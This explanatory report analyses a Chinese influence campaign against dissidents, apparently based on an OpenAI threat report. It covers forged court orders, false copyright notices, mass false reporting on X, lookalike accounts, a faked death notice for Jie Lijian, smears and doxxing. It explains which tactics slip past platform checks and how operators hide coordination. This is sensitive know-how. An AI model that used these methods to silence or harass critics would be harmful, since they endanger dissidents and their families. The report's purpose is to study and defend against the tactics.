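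The numbers count attempts, and Volokh thinks Google spotted and ignored most of the forgeries. Only a few, such as the MergeworthRX one, succeeded. The failed attempt the official described would therefore be quite ordinary. But most of the data is a decade old and comes mainly from one company, so it can't show how well social media platforms check orders today.

Some of the forgeries looked homemade, and others seemed to come from "reputation management" companies, which clients pay to clean up their search results. A government that wanted to silence a critic could submit the same kind of document through the same web form. A police force might have more staff to produce forgeries, but even a perfect copy of a county court order fails if the reviewer looks up the case and finds no record of it.

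Volokh argues that platforms are the first line of defence against fraudulent orders only while the law lets them refuse to comply. When he wrote, Congress was considering removing platforms' immunity from libel claims if they failed to act on a court order. That would help people who have won real cases and currently depend on a company's goodwill. It would also give platforms a reason to remove content before checking the order, which would make forged orders much more useful.

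### Michael Arnstein and other forgers

People have gone to prison for forging court orders to get online material removed. Michael Arnstein, who ran the Natural Sapphire Company, a New York jeweller, was angry about bad reviews. He first won a genuine libel case and used the result to get material removed, according to prosecutors cited by Courthouse News, and then began forging orders.

*Manhattan Businessman Sentenced To Nine Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes a scheme that lasted from February 2014 to February 2017. The businessman, Arnstein, and others forged a federal judge's signature on more than ten orders listing websites that criticised his business. He sent the orders to Google and asked it to drop the sites from its search results. The US attorney said the forgeries "may have worked in the short term". Google later helped the investigators.

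Arnstein pleaded guilty to conspiring to forge the judge's signature. The charge carried up to five years in prison, and his plea agreement estimated a sentencing range of 12 to 18 months. The sentencing judge gave him nine months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release that began with five months of home detention. Arnstein also had to pay a $20,000 fine and do 200 hours of community service.

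He had been through the process once and knew what a successful order looked like, which the operators in the user's account may not have known. But he was easy to trace because every order he sent concerned his own company. The operators would have been harder to trace this way, since a forged order against a dissident doesn't point so directly to an office in China.

Don Lichterman, who ran small music labels, forged a court order to send to WordPress, which hosted a blog he considered libellous, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases*. His case is closer to the user's story in one respect, because WordPress could remove the posts themselves, while Google Search could only make pages harder to find. A court found another forger, Garner Ted Aukerman, in contempt over an order that no court had entered. Volokh wrote about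 such a forgery and later found what seemed to be a court entry ordering the removal of his own article, as he recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry'*.

### Which forgery law applies

The charge against Arnstein would probably not work against someone who forged a county court order, because the law it rested on covers only the judges, officers and seals of "any court of the United States, or of any Territory thereof". That law, 18 U.S.C. § 505, makes it a crime to forge a judge's signature or a court's seal to authenticate a document, or to knowingly join in using such a forgery. The maximum sentence is five years.

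A county court is not normally a "court of the United States" in the legal sense, because a state created it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, in Title 28, applies the phrase to the Supreme Court, the federal appeals and district courts, and certain other courts that Congress set up. That definition governs Title 28 and is only a guide to Title 18. Title 18 has its own short provision, *Court of the United States defined*, which adds the federal district courts of Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the Virgin Islands. Congress would have had little need to add these three territorial courts if the phrase already covered every county court.

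Section 505 therefore very probably doesn't cover the forgery that the official described. Prosecutors still use federal forgery law when the signature belongs to a federal judge. In November 2025, a Pennsylvania lawyer was sentenced to 15 months in prison for twice forging a federal judge's signature, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Hollidaysburg Lawyer Sentenced to Prison for Forging U.S. District Judge's Signature* (2025).

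Other federal charges are possible but fit poorly. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and getting a critic's account suspended is hard to describe as obtaining either. Prosecutors might do better to treat the forgery as one act in a wider campaign of harassment. They charged the 34 Beijing police officers with conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, and a similar charge would not depend on which court's name was on the document.

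State law is a more natural fit. Texas is a useful example because its penal code covers fake court papers in several places, though nothing suggests that the operators used the name of a Texas court. Section 32.48 of the Texas Penal Code, in its chapter on fraud, makes it an offence to have a document delivered that simulates a judgment or other court process, with the intent that the recipient act on it. The recipient does not have to be deceived, so an operator who sent a platform a fake judgment could be guilty even if the platform threw it away. The offence is a Class A misdemeanour, which carries up to a year in jail, and a repeat offence is a felony.

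Section 32.21 of the same chapter covers the general crime of forgery, which includes making or passing a document that purports to be the act of someone who did not authorise it. Prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud or harm another person, and getting a dissident's account suspended by fraud seems to qualify as harm. The offence is usually at least a state jail felony, with a sentence of up to two years.

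Section 37.10 of the Texas Penal Code, in the chapter *Perjury and Other Falsification*, applies to anyone who makes or presents a document they know is false, intending others to take it for a genuine governmental record. The chapter counts court orders, including those from other states' courts, as governmental records. A forged Ohio county court order could therefore fall under Texas law if the crime had enough connection with Texas. Here too, an intent to defraud or harm raises the offence from a misdemeanour to a felony.

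Other states word their offences differently. A prosecutor would first need to know which county's court the operators imitated and where the platform received the documents, but OpenAI's account includes neither fact.

### False copyright notices, deceived judges and fake data requests

A person can try to remove a critic's work without going to court by making a false copyright claim. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can notify a platform that a user has copied their work. The platform has a strong reason to comply because it keeps its protection from copyright damages only if it acts promptly on valid notices. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, so a series of false notices can threaten a whole account. An ordinary complaint that a post breaks the platform's rules doesn't create this legal pressure.

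Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes how somebody copied a British tax research group's article onto a fake website, then told Google that the original was the copy. The article criticized Mogul Press, which the group called a fake public relations firm. Similarly, a complainant claimed to own Volokh's study of takedown fraud and asked Google to remove the law review's version, but The Volokh Conspiracy reported that Google had not blocked it.

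Checking a court docket doesn't help with a false copyright notice, since there is no case to look up. The reviewer has to find out who published the material first. The accused user can send a counter-notice, but the law requires it to include a name, address and telephone number, and the platform passes it to the complainant. A dissident who fears the Chinese police should talk to a lawyer before sending one.

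Fraudulent orders that a judge signed are harder to catch than forged ones. Volokh describes reputation companies that apparently invent a defendant, file a lawsuit, and have the invented defendant admit to everything. The court sees that both sides agree and approves the order. In other cases, a real person signs a false confession to writing the post, sometimes in front of a notary. The Texas Attorney General accused a company called Solvera of deceiving judges in Harris County with lawsuits involving fictitious plaintiffs and defendants.

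An order obtained through a sham lawsuit has a real case number, signature and docket entry, so the clerk will confirm it. The author of the post is the person most likely to expose the fraud, by showing that the supposed defendant didn't write the post. The ChatGPT user's official described forged documents, not a sham lawsuit. A sham lawsuit would have been more convincing, but it would have required filing papers with an American court and perhaps deceiving or recruiting an American lawyer.

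Fake police requests, by contrast, are meant to obtain information about a user, such as a name, a telephone number or private messages, and the sender may want the account to stay open. In the United States, Google requires at least a subpoena for basic subscriber details in an ordinary criminal case, a court order for records such as the sender and recipient of an email, and a search warrant for the contents. In civil cases, Google accepts demands from two named California courts, or from elsewhere once a California court has formally adopted them, and its policy is to notify the user before handing anything over.

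These requirements are rightly stricter than those of the web form for removing a page. A platform that discovers a forgery can restore a dissident's post, but it can't take back an address it has already given to people looking for the dissident.

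## Mass false reports and lookalike accounts

Reporting a post takes a few taps, and a false report can't be exposed by looking up a case, as a forged court order can. According to the ChatGPT user, operators filed thousands of reports against one critic, Hui Bo, on the social network X and made dozens of copies of his account. The copies and the restriction on Hui's account were public, but only X could see the reports.

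### What makes a report false

In coordinated false reporting, one party organises many complaints to a platform about violations that did not happen or that the organiser provoked. Meta calls this mass reporting. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced that the company would remove networks of people who work together to report an account or post "to get it incorrectly taken down".

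The word "incorrectly" matters because large numbers of people also report posts honestly. If someone posts a death threat against a footballer, thousands of fans may report it within the hour, many because a friend asked them to. Even when these reports are coordinated, the fans correctly believe that the post breaks the rules. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the company's current policy on fake accounts and manipulation, allows good-faith reports and forbids large numbers of false or duplicate ones. X has to infer good faith from how people behave.

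Mass false reporting is a different tactic from posting abusive replies, though the same people may use both. Meta has a separate term, brigading, for posting or commenting in bulk as a group to harass or silence someone. Anyone can see the replies, but the target of a report may learn of it only when the platform imposes a penalty.

Governments can also openly ask platforms to remove material. The platform then knows who is asking, can refuse, and can publish a count. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, for example, records that the company removed three accounts and 12 posts that year after orders under the European Union's rules on terrorist content. X also lets police forces send automated reports if they identify themselves and get its consent first. The operators in the user's account hid behind fake personas, so X could not treat their complaints as a request from the Chinese police. A request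 in the ministry's name to silence a critic of the Communist Party would probably have failed.

### The campaign against Hui Bo

The ChatGPT user said that operators first posted insulting replies to Hui's posts to provoke him into arguing back, then filed thousands of reports against his answers, accusing him of breaking X's standards. They wanted to get X's automated systems to downgrade his account, and the user claimed that X did restrict it. The user also claimed that operators had created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the copies instead.

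Provoking Hui first would have made the reports harder to dismiss. Someone who has been insulted all day may well reply with an insult, and a moderator who sees only that reply may find a real violation. To understand what happened, the moderator would have to read the whole exchange and notice that the accounts Hui was answering were connected.

On 29 November 2025, OpenAI found a warning screen over Hui's X account. The real account behind it had a blue checkmark and 11,055 followers. A search for his name returned other accounts with the same name and profile picture, and his real account was not among the top results. Some of the copies displayed an email address and phone number that were not on Hui's own profile. OpenAI suggested that this might be a further attempt to harass him, but did not say whose details they were.

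OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the abusive reports, or how. The restriction doesn't prove that anyone did, because X restricts accounts for several reasons. X tells users that a notice can follow a breach of its rules or a valid legal request from an authorised body. X may have restricted Hui for an unrelated reason, and the operators may have noticed and claimed credit. Neither X nor Hui appears to have commented publicly.

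The lookalike accounts are better evidence. OpenAI found many of them crowding Hui out of the search results, as the user had described, though nobody has shown who made them.

The lookalike accounts may not fully explain why Hui's real account was missing from the top results. X's penalties include excluding a user's posts from search. If X also ranks restricted accounts lower when people search for a name, the restriction could have hidden Hui's account and left the copies in the top results. The false reports and lookalike accounts would then have worked better together than separately.

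The blue checkmark does little to help a reader identify the real Hui. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the European Commission decided that X's checkmark misled people because any user could buy one without X verifying their identity. *X Appeals EU DSA Fine* (2026) reports that X has appealed the decision and its fine of 120 million euros. An account's age and past posts are better clues, as is a link from a website the person is known to run.

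Hui's account was still active on 30 November. On the public evidence, he had become harder to find but had not lost his account.

### Bluesky and @xu96175836

The ChatGPT user said that operators had also created fake accounts in the names of leading dissidents on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, to pre-empt the dissidents' own use of it. The copies on X competed with real accounts that already had followers, but a dissident who joined Bluesky after the fakes appeared would have to persuade people that the newest account was the genuine one.

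OpenAI searched Bluesky by hand and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui. A free online tool showed that all five were created on 5 December 2024. The shared date is good evidence that one person or group made all five, but it doesn't show who. OpenAI also found smaller batches of accounts that appeared to impersonate Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School whom Spamouflage has often targeted.

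Other operations from China were using Bluesky around that time. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes one that posted on both sides of divisive American political debates on Bluesky and X.

A separate status report described a campaign against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. The user claimed that operators had used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile public comments about the account, send its owner terrorist images by direct message, and file false reports. OpenAI doesn't explain the purpose of the images, which may have been to frighten the owner.

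OpenAI reported no match for this campaign. Outsiders can't see direct messages or complaints, so OpenAI couldn't check two of the three tactics. The hostile comments were supposedly public, so the lack of a match there is slightly more informative, though X may have removed them before OpenAI looked. This account, too, was still active on 30 November.

The user once suggested that AI-generated "screenshots" had accompanied some of the false reports as evidence. Briefly's news summary, *The Chinese government's ChatGPT account revealed a global operation to silence dissidents*, overstates this, reporting that OpenAI said "many" of the false reports included such images. OpenAI gave no number and has not published any of the images.

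X should be able to expose a fake screenshot of a post on its platform easily, because it can look up the original. A fake would be harder to expose if it showed something X can't check, such as a conversation on another service or an unrecorded live video call.

### How volume can mislead a moderation system

An invented example shows why many reports against a post can be persuasive when they shouldn't be. Suppose that among posts of a certain kind, one breaks the rules for every 20 that don't, so the probability that a given post breaks them is about 5 per cent. Suppose also that users are three times as likely to report a post that breaks the rules as one that doesn't. Each independent report then triples the odds that the post breaks the rules.

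After three reports, the odds are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 20, or 27 to 20. This is a probability of 27 / (27 + 20), or about 57 per cent, so the post now probably breaks the rules.

Now suppose one operator sent all three reports and would have sent them whatever the post said. The reports were just as likely to arrive if the post was innocent, so they contain no information about it, and the odds stay at 1 to 20.

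| Reports in the invented example | Chance of a violation if the reports are independent | Chance if one operator sends them all regardless of content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% | about 5% |
| 1 | about 13% | about 5% |
| 2 | about 31% | about 5% |
| 3 | about 57% | about 5% |

A system that wrongly treated the operator's reports as independent would raise its estimate of the chance of a violation with each one. After ten reports the estimate would be above 99.9 per cent, when the true figure was still about 5 per cent. Thousands of reports are no better evidence than three if the same people sent them all for the same reason.

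Provocation, by contrast, changes the odds before anyone files a report. If an exchange of insults raised the odds that Hui had broken a rule from 1:20 to 1:4, the starting probability would be 20 per cent instead of about 5, and three apparently independent reports would raise it to 87 per cent. Discovering that one operator had sent all three would return it to 20 per cent, not 5, because Hui might really have broken a rule in his reply.

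Real moderation systems are more complicated than this, and X doesn't publish how it weighs reports. Automated systems may use reports only to decide which posts to examine first, in which case mass false reports do less damage. But the user's drafts described ways to trigger automated penalties on several platforms, so the operators evidently believed that some systems respond to the number of reports.

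Counting accounts instead of reports doesn't solve the problem, because accounts are cheap. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were probably storing them until they were old enough to look established. Meta filed the case under fraud and did not connect it with false reporting, but a buyer could use such accounts for either. Meta also said it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and estimated that fakes still made up about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily users.

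### Earlier cases in Vietnam and at Zoom

In an earlier case of mass reporting, a network in Vietnam falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. Meta removed the network in 2021. According to Gleicher, its members sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, similar to what the ChatGPT user claimed about Hui. Meta could count the complaints from its internal records, as X could in Hui's case.

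Some of the Vietnamese operators also ran lookalike accounts. They changed the name and gender on a fake account to resemble the target, then reported the target's real account as the impostor. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the operators behind Hui's lookalikes used them this way, although dozens of copies with his picture would have made such a complaint easier to believe.

Vietnam's government, however, said the accounts Meta removed had belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

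The closest precedent for fabricated evidence is the US case against Xinjiang (Julien) Jin, a former Zoom employee who was the company's main contact with Chinese police and intelligence services. Prosecutors first charged him in December 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, Jin and others allegedly ended at least four of the Tiananmen commemorations held on Zoom in May and June 2020.

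They needed a reason that Zoom's American staff would accept. Prosecutors say Jin's co-conspirators opened email and Zoom accounts in other people's names, including those of Chinese dissidents. They allegedly used these accounts to fabricate evidence that the meetings' hosts and participants supported terrorism, incited violence or distributed child pornography. Some of the evidence was screenshots of supposed participants' profiles. One profile picture showed a masked person holding a flag like that of Islamic State.

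Jin then allegedly used the complaints to persuade Zoom executives in the United States to end meetings and suspend or close the hosts' accounts. The fabricated evidence concerned live calls, which are harder for a company to check afterwards than stored posts, and any company would want to act quickly on accusations of this kind.

The amended complaint of April 2023 traces the conduct back to 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee*, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, asked Zoom to end the meetings of a dissident in New York. Jin allegedly identified the dissident's accounts and had the meetings moved to a "quarantine zone", a server known for slow responses. He later worked to block the accounts. Someone in a slow meeting might have blamed their own internet connection, just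 as a user whose posts disappear from searches may not realise that the platform has penalised them.

Two of the ten defendants are officials of the regulator. Dakota Cary, a consultant who follows Chinese cyber policy, told CyberScoop that it was unexpected for the regulator to pass tasks or information to the police.

Zoom has partly backed the prosecutors' version. A spokesperson said the company's investigation found that Jin had shut down several meetings and accounts, NBC New York reported. But no court has tested the charges. All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the amended complaint, and they are presumed innocent.

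Unlike the operators in the campaign against Hui, Jin allegedly worked from inside the company that received the complaints. A trusted employee could forward a few shocking complaints to the right executive and ask for action. Operators without anyone inside X would have had to use the same forms as everyone else, which may be why the user emphasised numbers. Both cases involve fake accounts and invented violations, as well as fake screenshots, which the user mentioned only once. These similarities make it more plausible that the Chinese police would try something like this, but they are not evidence that anyone filed reports against Hui.

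### Platform rules against false reports

X's rules forbid almost everything the user described. Its current policy bans sending false or duplicate reports in large numbers, by hand or automatically, and bans organising others to misuse the reporting tools to get an account restricted. It also bans impersonation. A parody account has to label itself and can't use the same picture as the person it imitates, so Hui's lookalikes could not have qualified as parody.

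Under X's *Misuse of Reporting Features Policy* (2023), an earlier and fuller version of its reporting rules, X might consider how many reports an account sent compared with the average, and what share of them led to action. It could make a suspicious account complete a challenge before accepting another report from it, stop processing its reports for a time, or permanently suspend it in severe cases.

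The share of reports that lead to action is a sensible measure because it doesn't depend on volume. If Hui's followers organised to report the accounts copying his, X would see dozens of people reporting the same accounts on the same day, just as it would in a false reporting campaign. A rule based only on the number of reports would punish the followers along with the operators, even though most of the followers' reports would be correct.

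The same measure is weaker against provoked violations. If Hui answered an insult with an insult and X penalised him, the operators' reports would count as successful and make their accounts look more reliable. Disposable accounts are also a problem, because an account that sends one false report and is then abandoned has no record to judge.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now forbids people to use fake accounts, pages or groups to misuse its reporting systems "to harass, intimidate or silence others". An older version in the company's change log was broader in one respect, because it forbade misusing the systems to harass others without requiring a fake account. The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. The current wording, read literally, would not cover people in a similar network who reported from their own real accounts, though Meta could still act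 against them under another rule.

It is hard to tell how often Meta enforces the rule. Its August 2026 threat report has sections on fraud, influence operations, terrorist organisations and hired surveillance, but none on mass reporting. Meta could have good reason to say little, since explaining in detail how it detects false reports would help people evade detection. But without more information, dissidents cannot judge how well Meta protects them.

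### European law and the right to appeal

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes part of this a legal obligation. Article 23 requires online platforms to act when someone frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" complaints, by not processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must warn the person first, according to the text in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025), and judge each case individually, according to the version in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*.

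These conditions protect honest people who sometimes get things wrong, but they also help a patient operator. An account that sends a single false report hasn't done so frequently, so a thousand such accounts can each stay below the threshold unless the platform works out that they belong together. If someone is provoked into an insult, a report about it may not be manifestly unfounded.

Article 23 also might not cover reports like those against Hui. It applies to notices about illegal content and complaints about a platform's decisions. Operators who reported his replies for breaking X's own standards were not necessarily claiming that the replies were illegal, so the article might not require X to stop processing their reports. X could still do so under its own policy.

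Users can appeal a platform's wrong decision. X accepts appeals against penalties under its authenticity policy, and X's *Our range of enforcement options* says that users can challenge a suspension through the app or by filing a report. X admits that it sometimes suspends real people by mistake. But an appeal comes after the damage is done, and appealing takes the target more effort than filing a new batch of reports takes the operators, so a dissident who wins an appeal may soon have to file another.

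Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies handled more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The error rate across all moderation decisions is probably lower, because people are more likely to contest the bad ones, but the figure suggests that an outside review is worth requesting.

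The review works less well for whole accounts, which the operators hoped to bring down. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes at one of these bodies in the year to March 2026. In the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not hand over the content the reviewers needed. Dissidents should therefore save copies of their posts, and of the abuse they were answering, before losing access.

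### Detecting coordinated reports

Outside researchers can do little to study false reporting directly because they can't see the reports. They can still look for public accounts that share the same text, links or timing. For useful research on detecting coordinated reports, a platform would need to share its records, perhaps with names removed, or study them itself and publish the results.

A platform has much better evidence because it can check whether the accounts that reported a post opened on the same day, use the same devices or internet addresses, or keep reporting the same people. If it concludes that several accounts have the same operator, it can count their reports as one. In the invented example, that would reduce the figure after three reports from 57 per cent to 13 per cent. If the platform also knew that the operator reported posts regardless of their content, it could ignore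 the reports, and the figure would return to 5 per cent.

This would sometimes hurt honest users. Three friends who report a real threat from the same house may look like one operator with three accounts. Giving less weight to reports from new accounts would limit fake ones, but a report from a frightened person who joined last week would also count for less. Sending every heavily reported post to a human moderator would avoid some of these mistakes, but real threats might stay up longer while moderators worked through the false reports.

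According to OpenAI, the group from China that asked ChatGPT for insults against Teacher Li in 2026 had studied Facebook in detail, including its reporting mechanisms. The group created backup accounts and kept the activity of different accounts separate so that the platform would not detect the coordination. OpenAI says the group studied Facebook's features to reach more people and avoid disruption, and doesn't accuse it of filing false reports. But the same precautions would make false reports look more independent than they were.

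Dissidents can make the tactic less effective by listing their real accounts on a website they control, registering their names on new platforms before they need them, and asking followers to report copies. They can also ignore provocations, which would leave the operators with fewer angry replies to report, but people whose work is arguing in public would then be partly silencing themselves, as the operators want.

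## Announcing the death of a living dissident

In August 2023, false reports that the dissident Jie Lijian had died spread on the Chinese internet. The ChatGPT user later said that "cyber special operations" teams had carried out the hoax by making a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posting them online in bulk.

### Who Jie is

The dissident lawyer Chen Guangcheng said on a Center for Human Rights podcast (2026) that Jie moved from China to California before the coronavirus pandemic. Jie told the BBC that Chinese police arrested him in 2018 for joining a protest over factory pay, interrogated him for three days, and took him to a psychiatric hospital, where he received treatment without his consent. He tried to sue the police to get his health record changed, according to the BBC's *'I had anti-government views so they treated me for schizophrenia'*.

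In the United States, he made psychiatric detention one of his main subjects. A photograph in Radio Free Asia's *Influencer locked up in psychiatric hospital, prompting social media outrage* (2025) shows him acting out the torture he says he suffered, in a street display in Hollywood in October 2022. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders included a chapter on his story in a report on psychiatric detention. The ChatGPT user also described attacks on that group.

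Jie now leads the China Democracy Party International Alliance, an organisation of overseas dissidents, and often protests outside Chinese consulates. In January 2026 a guard at the Los Angeles consulate pepper-sprayed demonstrators, and Jie was among those who announced they would sue, according to *Protesters Who Celebrated Maduro's Capture Set to Sue Beijing, LA Chinese Consulate* (Fang, 2026).

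### The rumours of August 2023

The best evidence that the hoax took place is an October 2023 report by Voice of America's Chinese service, which came out long before OpenAI's report. OpenAI quotes it as describing "mass-produced and widely reposted messages" about Jie's death. The messages included fake obituaries, memorial photographs, mourning halls and gravestones.

OpenAI also found an X account whose name translates as "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". In China, committees with such names organise the mourning for prominent people, so the name would have made the news look more formal than a rumour. The owner created the account in July 2023, first posted in August, published an obituary on 24 August, and stopped posting in April 2024. The date of the first post suggests that the owner set up the account for the hoax.

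OpenAI did not attribute the account to any specific operation, and said only that it closely resembled what the user had described. The user could also have known about the obituary and the gravestone without taking part in the hoax. Both were in Voice of America's article, which had been public for about two years by October 2025, and a police employee who wanted to claim credit for the hoax could have read it.

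Some press coverage has altered the story. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* describes plans to fake a death by "generating images of a gravestone" and says the rumours came later. In OpenAI's account, operators had already faked the death when the user described it. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone used AI to make the gravestone photographs, and it documents only one faked death.

OpenAI doesn't quote Jie on the hoax either. He didn't mention it in the messages he recorded in hospital in July 2026, which the Center for Human Rights published after men attacked him in New York.

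The hoax did not silence him or cut him off from other activists. In November 2023 he protested at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, where police arrested him, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Statement on CCP-Organized Attacks and SFPD Inaction During APEC Meeting*. A month later his X account carried an open letter in which hundreds of overseas activists called for a prisoner's release, according to Radio Free's *Calls grow for release of man tortured for doxxing Xi's daughter* (2023).

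### What a false death notice can do

A death notice makes a factual claim, and people who believe it will change what they do, whereas readers can ignore an insult as opinion. The effects below are inferences from how such a notice works, and none has been publicly documented in Jie's case.

One effect of a fake obituary is fear, because it shows the person that a stranger has imagined their death in detail, down to the gravestone. Jie already had reasons to worry. In the months before the Beijing Winter Olympics, he noticed a man photographing demonstrators and suspected that the man was stalking them. About a week later, a car hit Jie's bicycle at high speed, according to Chinascope's *Rights Activist in California Received Threats to His Life*. Chinascope reported a suspicion, but no proof, that the Communist Party was involved.

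The same obituary would probably be more frightening today. In July 2026 a man attacked Akio Yaita, a journalist and critic of Beijing, in Taiwan. Police arrested a Hong Kong resident at the airport that day, and early official findings pointed to a political motive, according to *Recent incidents raise concerns of escalating CCP transnational repression* (Fu, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group ChinaAid. In September a car crash involving the Taiwanese comedian Huang Yi-hao turned out to be deliberate, according to *Violent attacks on critics of China in Taiwan raise concern* (ABC News, 2026).

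Relatives in China may suffer more than the target, who knows the news is false. China blocks X, so a cousin who reads the obituary on a Chinese website can't easily check whether Jie has posted since. The cousin can get round the block with special software or phone Jie, but contact with a dissident abroad may attract police attention, so some relatives might decide it is safer not to ask.

A false report of death could also make a dissident lose contacts, because a factory worker in China who wants to pass on a story won't send it to someone they believe is dead. Regular followers would see that Jie was still posting, so the hoax would work mainly on people who knew his name but rarely looked at his account. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers because of harassment, but OpenAI doesn't say that Jie did.

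The report is hard for Jie to deny because people who believe the obituary may think somebody else has taken over his account. They may also suspect that a video is old or, more plausibly now than in 2023, made with AI. His most convincing reply would probably be to appear live with people his followers already trust, answer their questions and discuss the day's news.

A hoax can also make people slower to believe real news. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 three men followed Jie through Flushing, in New York, and beat him with sticks near the Queens Botanical Garden. He was unconscious for two days. Jie blames Chinese agents, but the public evidence doesn't establish who the men were. Anyone who remembered the false obituary had some reason to doubt the first reports of the attack until he appeared on video with his head in bandages. There's no sign that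 such doubts delayed help for him, but they could matter in a case that depended on supporters raising the alarm quickly.

### Hoaxes for money, hoaxes for politics, and threats

Dubawa's *Seven public figures who were victims of viral death hoaxes in 2023* defines a death hoax as a deliberate report of someone's death that later turns out to be false. This definition covers Jie's case, but also hoaxes whose makers have no interest in the person they falsely report dead.

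In December 2022 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found 61 websites announcing the deaths of celebrities, and at least 55 celebrities whose names and pictures the hoaxers had used on Facebook. Readers who clicked found a repeated headline instead of an article, and a pop-up telling them to update Adobe Flash Player, which Adobe had stopped supporting two years earlier. The "update" was malware, according to Thompson in *Lead Stories Uncovers Network of Cambodian Websites Pushing Death Hoaxes On Facebook*. One post mourned a "Talented Actor" without naming him. The hoaxers were using famous faces to get clicks, so it hardly mattered whether the actor or his family saw the post.

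Celebrity hoaxes are also easier to disprove. When Facebook users announced the death of the film star Jackie Chan in April 2022, Africa Check's *No, Jackie Chan not dead* pointed out that media outlets across the world would have covered it and that his verified accounts carried no such news. A lack of coverage would be much weaker evidence that Jie was alive, because few newspapers would report the death of an activist who is little known outside the Chinese diaspora.

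Political opponents have spread death hoaxes too. In February 2022, several Facebook pages announced the death of Jose Maria Sison, founder of the Communist Party of the Philippines, a day before his 83rd birthday. The post on one page, "Soldier's Life", included the words "REST IN HELL". Sison replied that the people spreading the rumour "are liars", according to VERA Files' *Joma Sison is NOT dead, denies rumors* (2022). The "Funeral Committee" account gave readers less reason to suspect a hoax, because its name suggested mourners, while the "Soldier's Life" post was openly hostile.

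Someone can also report a false death privately to a platform. Some platforms close or freeze a dead user's account when a relative sends proof, so a forged death certificate might lock a living person out of their account. This would be more like the forged county court papers than the Jie hoax, because only the platform's staff would have to believe it. The ChatGPT user described public posts, and OpenAI mentions no request to close Jie's account.

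A veiled death threat is a different tactic, and Jie received one by phone in 2026. In late May an SUV ran his car off a road in Utah. According to Chen, Jie told him that a cousin then called from China and urged Jie to come back because his life in the United States was not safe. Jie also told Chen that he could hear someone in the background telling the cousin what to say. Nobody has publicly identified the SUV's driver or the person in the background.

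The caller warned of future harm and told Jie he could avoid it by returning to China. The obituary contained no demand or statement of what anyone intended to do to him, so it is harder to treat as a threat under the law. The person who posted it could also claim to have been repeating a rumour.

### The smear against Wang Dan

Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had been accused of sexual abuse before the smear that the ChatGPT user described. The user said operators had invented claims tying Wang and two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI doesn't name the other two.

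When OpenAI searched for the three names together, it found matching material on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance and other sites. The posts seem to have started around the middle of 2023. They always named the same three people, often in homophobic and pornographic language. Gossip that spread by itself would probably have dropped or added a name. The fixed trio therefore suggests a common source, though it doesn't show that the source was the Chinese police.

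The smear is harder to answer than the death notice, which Jie can disprove by appearing. The smear starts from an accusation that someone did make against Wang, so a reader who checks the claims about the three dissidents will find that accusation and may assume the rest is true. The other two can hardly deny their part without repeating the story and linking their names to Wang's again.

The invented claims could harm the person who made the original accusation, because people who know that propagandists are exploiting a scandal may dismiss a sincere complaint as more propaganda. The original accusation could still be true, and OpenAI takes no position on it.

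Other critics of Beijing have described similar attacks. The journalist Sheng Xue said years earlier that she had faced an extensive character assassination campaign, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China's overseas critics under pressure from smear campaigns, cyber attacks*. A more recent target was Guan Heng, who had secretly filmed evidence of the detention camps in Xinjiang and was seeking asylum in the United States. In December 2025 Teacher Li reposted his story, and the videos soon passed three million views. A group of accounts then began attacking Guan across overseas Chinese forums, according to Human Rights in China's *The Smear Campaign Against Guan Heng*. The timing suggests that his sudden fame provoked them.

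### Publishing dissidents' personal details

According to the ChatGPT user, the purpose of the Spamouflage-linked website revealscum was to expose dissidents' personal details. The site could therefore do harm even if everything on it was true. Publishing someone's private details so that others can find or harass them is called doxxing, and OpenAI notes that US prosecutors had already accused Chinese police officers of doing this to a dissident.

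Among Chinese nationalists, the words "pro-Japan" in the site's logo are an accusation of disloyalty. The site would therefore give visitors a reason to dislike the people on it and information that could help in harassing them. OpenAI doesn't list the dissidents, so it isn't clear whether Jie was one of them. It also doesn't specify which details the site published.

A dissident can refute a false obituary by showing that they are alive, but a correction doesn't help when someone has published their real home address. Even if the hosting company removes the page, visitors may have saved copies. The dissident may have to move house or change phone number, and will not know who still has the old details.

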